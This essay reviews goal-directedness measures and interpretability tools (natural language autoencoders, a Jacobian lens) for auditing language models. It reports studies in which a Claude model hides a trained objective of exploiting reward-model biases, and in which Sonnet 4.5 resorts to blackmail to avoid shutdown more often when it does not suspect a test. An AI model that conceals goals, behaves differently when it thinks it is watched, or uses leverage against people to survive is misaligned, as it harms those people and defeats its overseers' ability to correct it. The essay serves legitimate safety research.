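$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi^*(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

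The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. For each decision, $s_D$ is the information available and $n_D$ is the number of options.

Suppose the mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG for cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

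MEG can't separate the cheese from the corner in the training mazes, because the two utility functions agree on every outcome. The scores can also match in new mazes. If we treat each of Mini and colleagues' mazes as one choice between cheese and corner, a rate of 71.4% gives a MEG of about 0.09 for both targets, because avoiding a target scores as high as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that adding a sign to the score would remove this ambiguity.

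MEG can miss a goal because of the variables chosen for the utility function. A mouse might always go to the cheese when the cheese is near and to the corner when it isn't, with each case arising half the time. Its MEG for the cheese is zero, the same as for a mouse that wanders at random. If the utility function can also depend on the distance to the cheese, the score rises to its maximum of 0.69. A mouse that would run for any cheese in sight also scores zero in a maze with no cheese.

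MEG can also identify the wrong goal. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues measured optimal agents while enlarging the target region. The score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more policies would reach it by luck. When an algorithm chose the utility function instead, the score stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the region and so seemed to be aiming only for those squares.

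Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a target only through some intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the target. If the mouse can affect the arrival of cheese only by pressing a lever, it will score at least as high for pressing the lever as for getting the cheese.

MEG depends only on behaviour, so a planner, a collection of heuristics and a lookup table get the same score if they make the same choices. It also works poorly for chatbots, because any system that acts without randomness counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, which for a language model are the text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues accept that looking inside a network could reveal which variables matter and give results that hold up better in new situations.

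Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that approaches cheese may be after this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger, and researchers can always describe a goal more finely. Rajcic and Søgaard think that probes for goals have the same problem. They are right that no finite set of tests fixes a goal in every detail. But many safety questions concern coarse differences, such as whether the mouse is after the cheese or the corner where the cheese usually sits. A new maze with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish these two goals, even if the mouse's exact goal remains unknown.

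### A model with a known hidden objective

Researchers rarely know a language model's goal, so they can't easily check whether a detection method gives the right answer. Marks and colleagues therefore trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the training and uses the model as a test.

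The objective concerns reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

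As in the maze problem, "put chocolate in recipes" and "do whatever reward models favour" predict the same recipes. The five biases left out of the second stage can serve as the new mazes, since a model that pursues high scores has a reason to act on them and a model with 47 separate habits doesn't. To identify the goal, an auditor has to do more than list the model's odd habits and find the invented study in its memory. They have to show that the model's knowledge of the study causes the habits.

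### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool for this job, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of a language model. One turns an activation vector $h$ into a short text $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training minimises the error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| h - \hat{h}(z) \big\|^2,$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The finished autoencoders recover about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable mainly by first training both copies on ordinary summaries.

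They tried it on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. At the line break, the method's text mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", rebuilt the activations from the original and edited text, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd. The method found a plan here, as the earlier study of Haiku had.

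Another experiment came closer to a criterion for detecting a goal. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The autoencoder's text included the fact that even numbers earned a reward, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and altered the model's activations to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

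This edit changed the model's choice by changing how it represented the value of an outcome, not by supplying a new answer. A test for a criterion should look for this kind of effect. But the criterion came from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the weights contain a lasting goal. The effect is also fragile, since the model's answers depend on the size of the reward and on details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

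In the audit, an AI agent questioned the model with the hidden objective and read its activations through the autoencoder. The agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found texts that linked this to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, did not reliably help. They revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connects them.

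The audit counted as a success if the agent established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. That knowledge is a very good lead, but it doesn't yet show that the model has a goal. A stronger test would edit this knowledge in the activations and check whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes. The autoencoder also started as a copy of the audited model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own memory of the invented study.

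False positives are common, partly because such texts often contain false details. Their general themes are more reliable, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. A reader can also mistake the topic of a conversation for something the model believes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, they flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and in both the user was designing tests.

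The method also misses things. In one set of tests, it detected the model's suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. What the method detects also depends on the layer. In the audited model, the output of an autoencoder near the middle mentioned reward models, while the output of one two-thirds of the way up mentioned only particular biases.

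### Words a model is ready to say

People can report an image that comes to mind, but not the processes that keep them upright. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this contrast to introduce a tool for finding the part of a model's activations that it could put into words. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute

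$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect that a small change in the activations at token $t$ has on the final layer at that token or a later one, $t'$. They average over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later.

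The lens can reveal intermediate steps within a single pass. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At one token in that sentence, the lens's list of words included "arithmetic" in the early layers, then "nine", then "seven". The activations behind these words also affect the model's output. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in its activations, it named rugby.

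The researchers then applied the lens to a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "survival" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the words that marked the scenario as artificial, blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

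The model's recognition that it was being tested had therefore been preventing some bad behaviour. This finding concerns how the model interprets its situation, and the goal behind the blackmail remains uncertain. "Leverage" could be part of a plan, but "survival" could be either a goal or just an accurate summary of the emails. Researchers could test this by removing only "survival" and checking whether the blackmail stops while the model still understands the emails. In the model with the hidden objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", which also identify the right topic but not what the model does with it.

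A word can appear without the model pursuing it. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying a text, the concept's name still appeared more often than when they didn't mention it, though less often than when they asked the models to think about it.

Conversely, a model can use information that the lens does not show. In one passage, the model correctly supplied an adjective as the next word, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked it to name the part of speech. The model had used the information without holding it in a form it was ready to report. The researchers caution that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might run automatically in the same way. A disposition stored in the weights could be of this kind, since it needs no fresh reasoning. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token.
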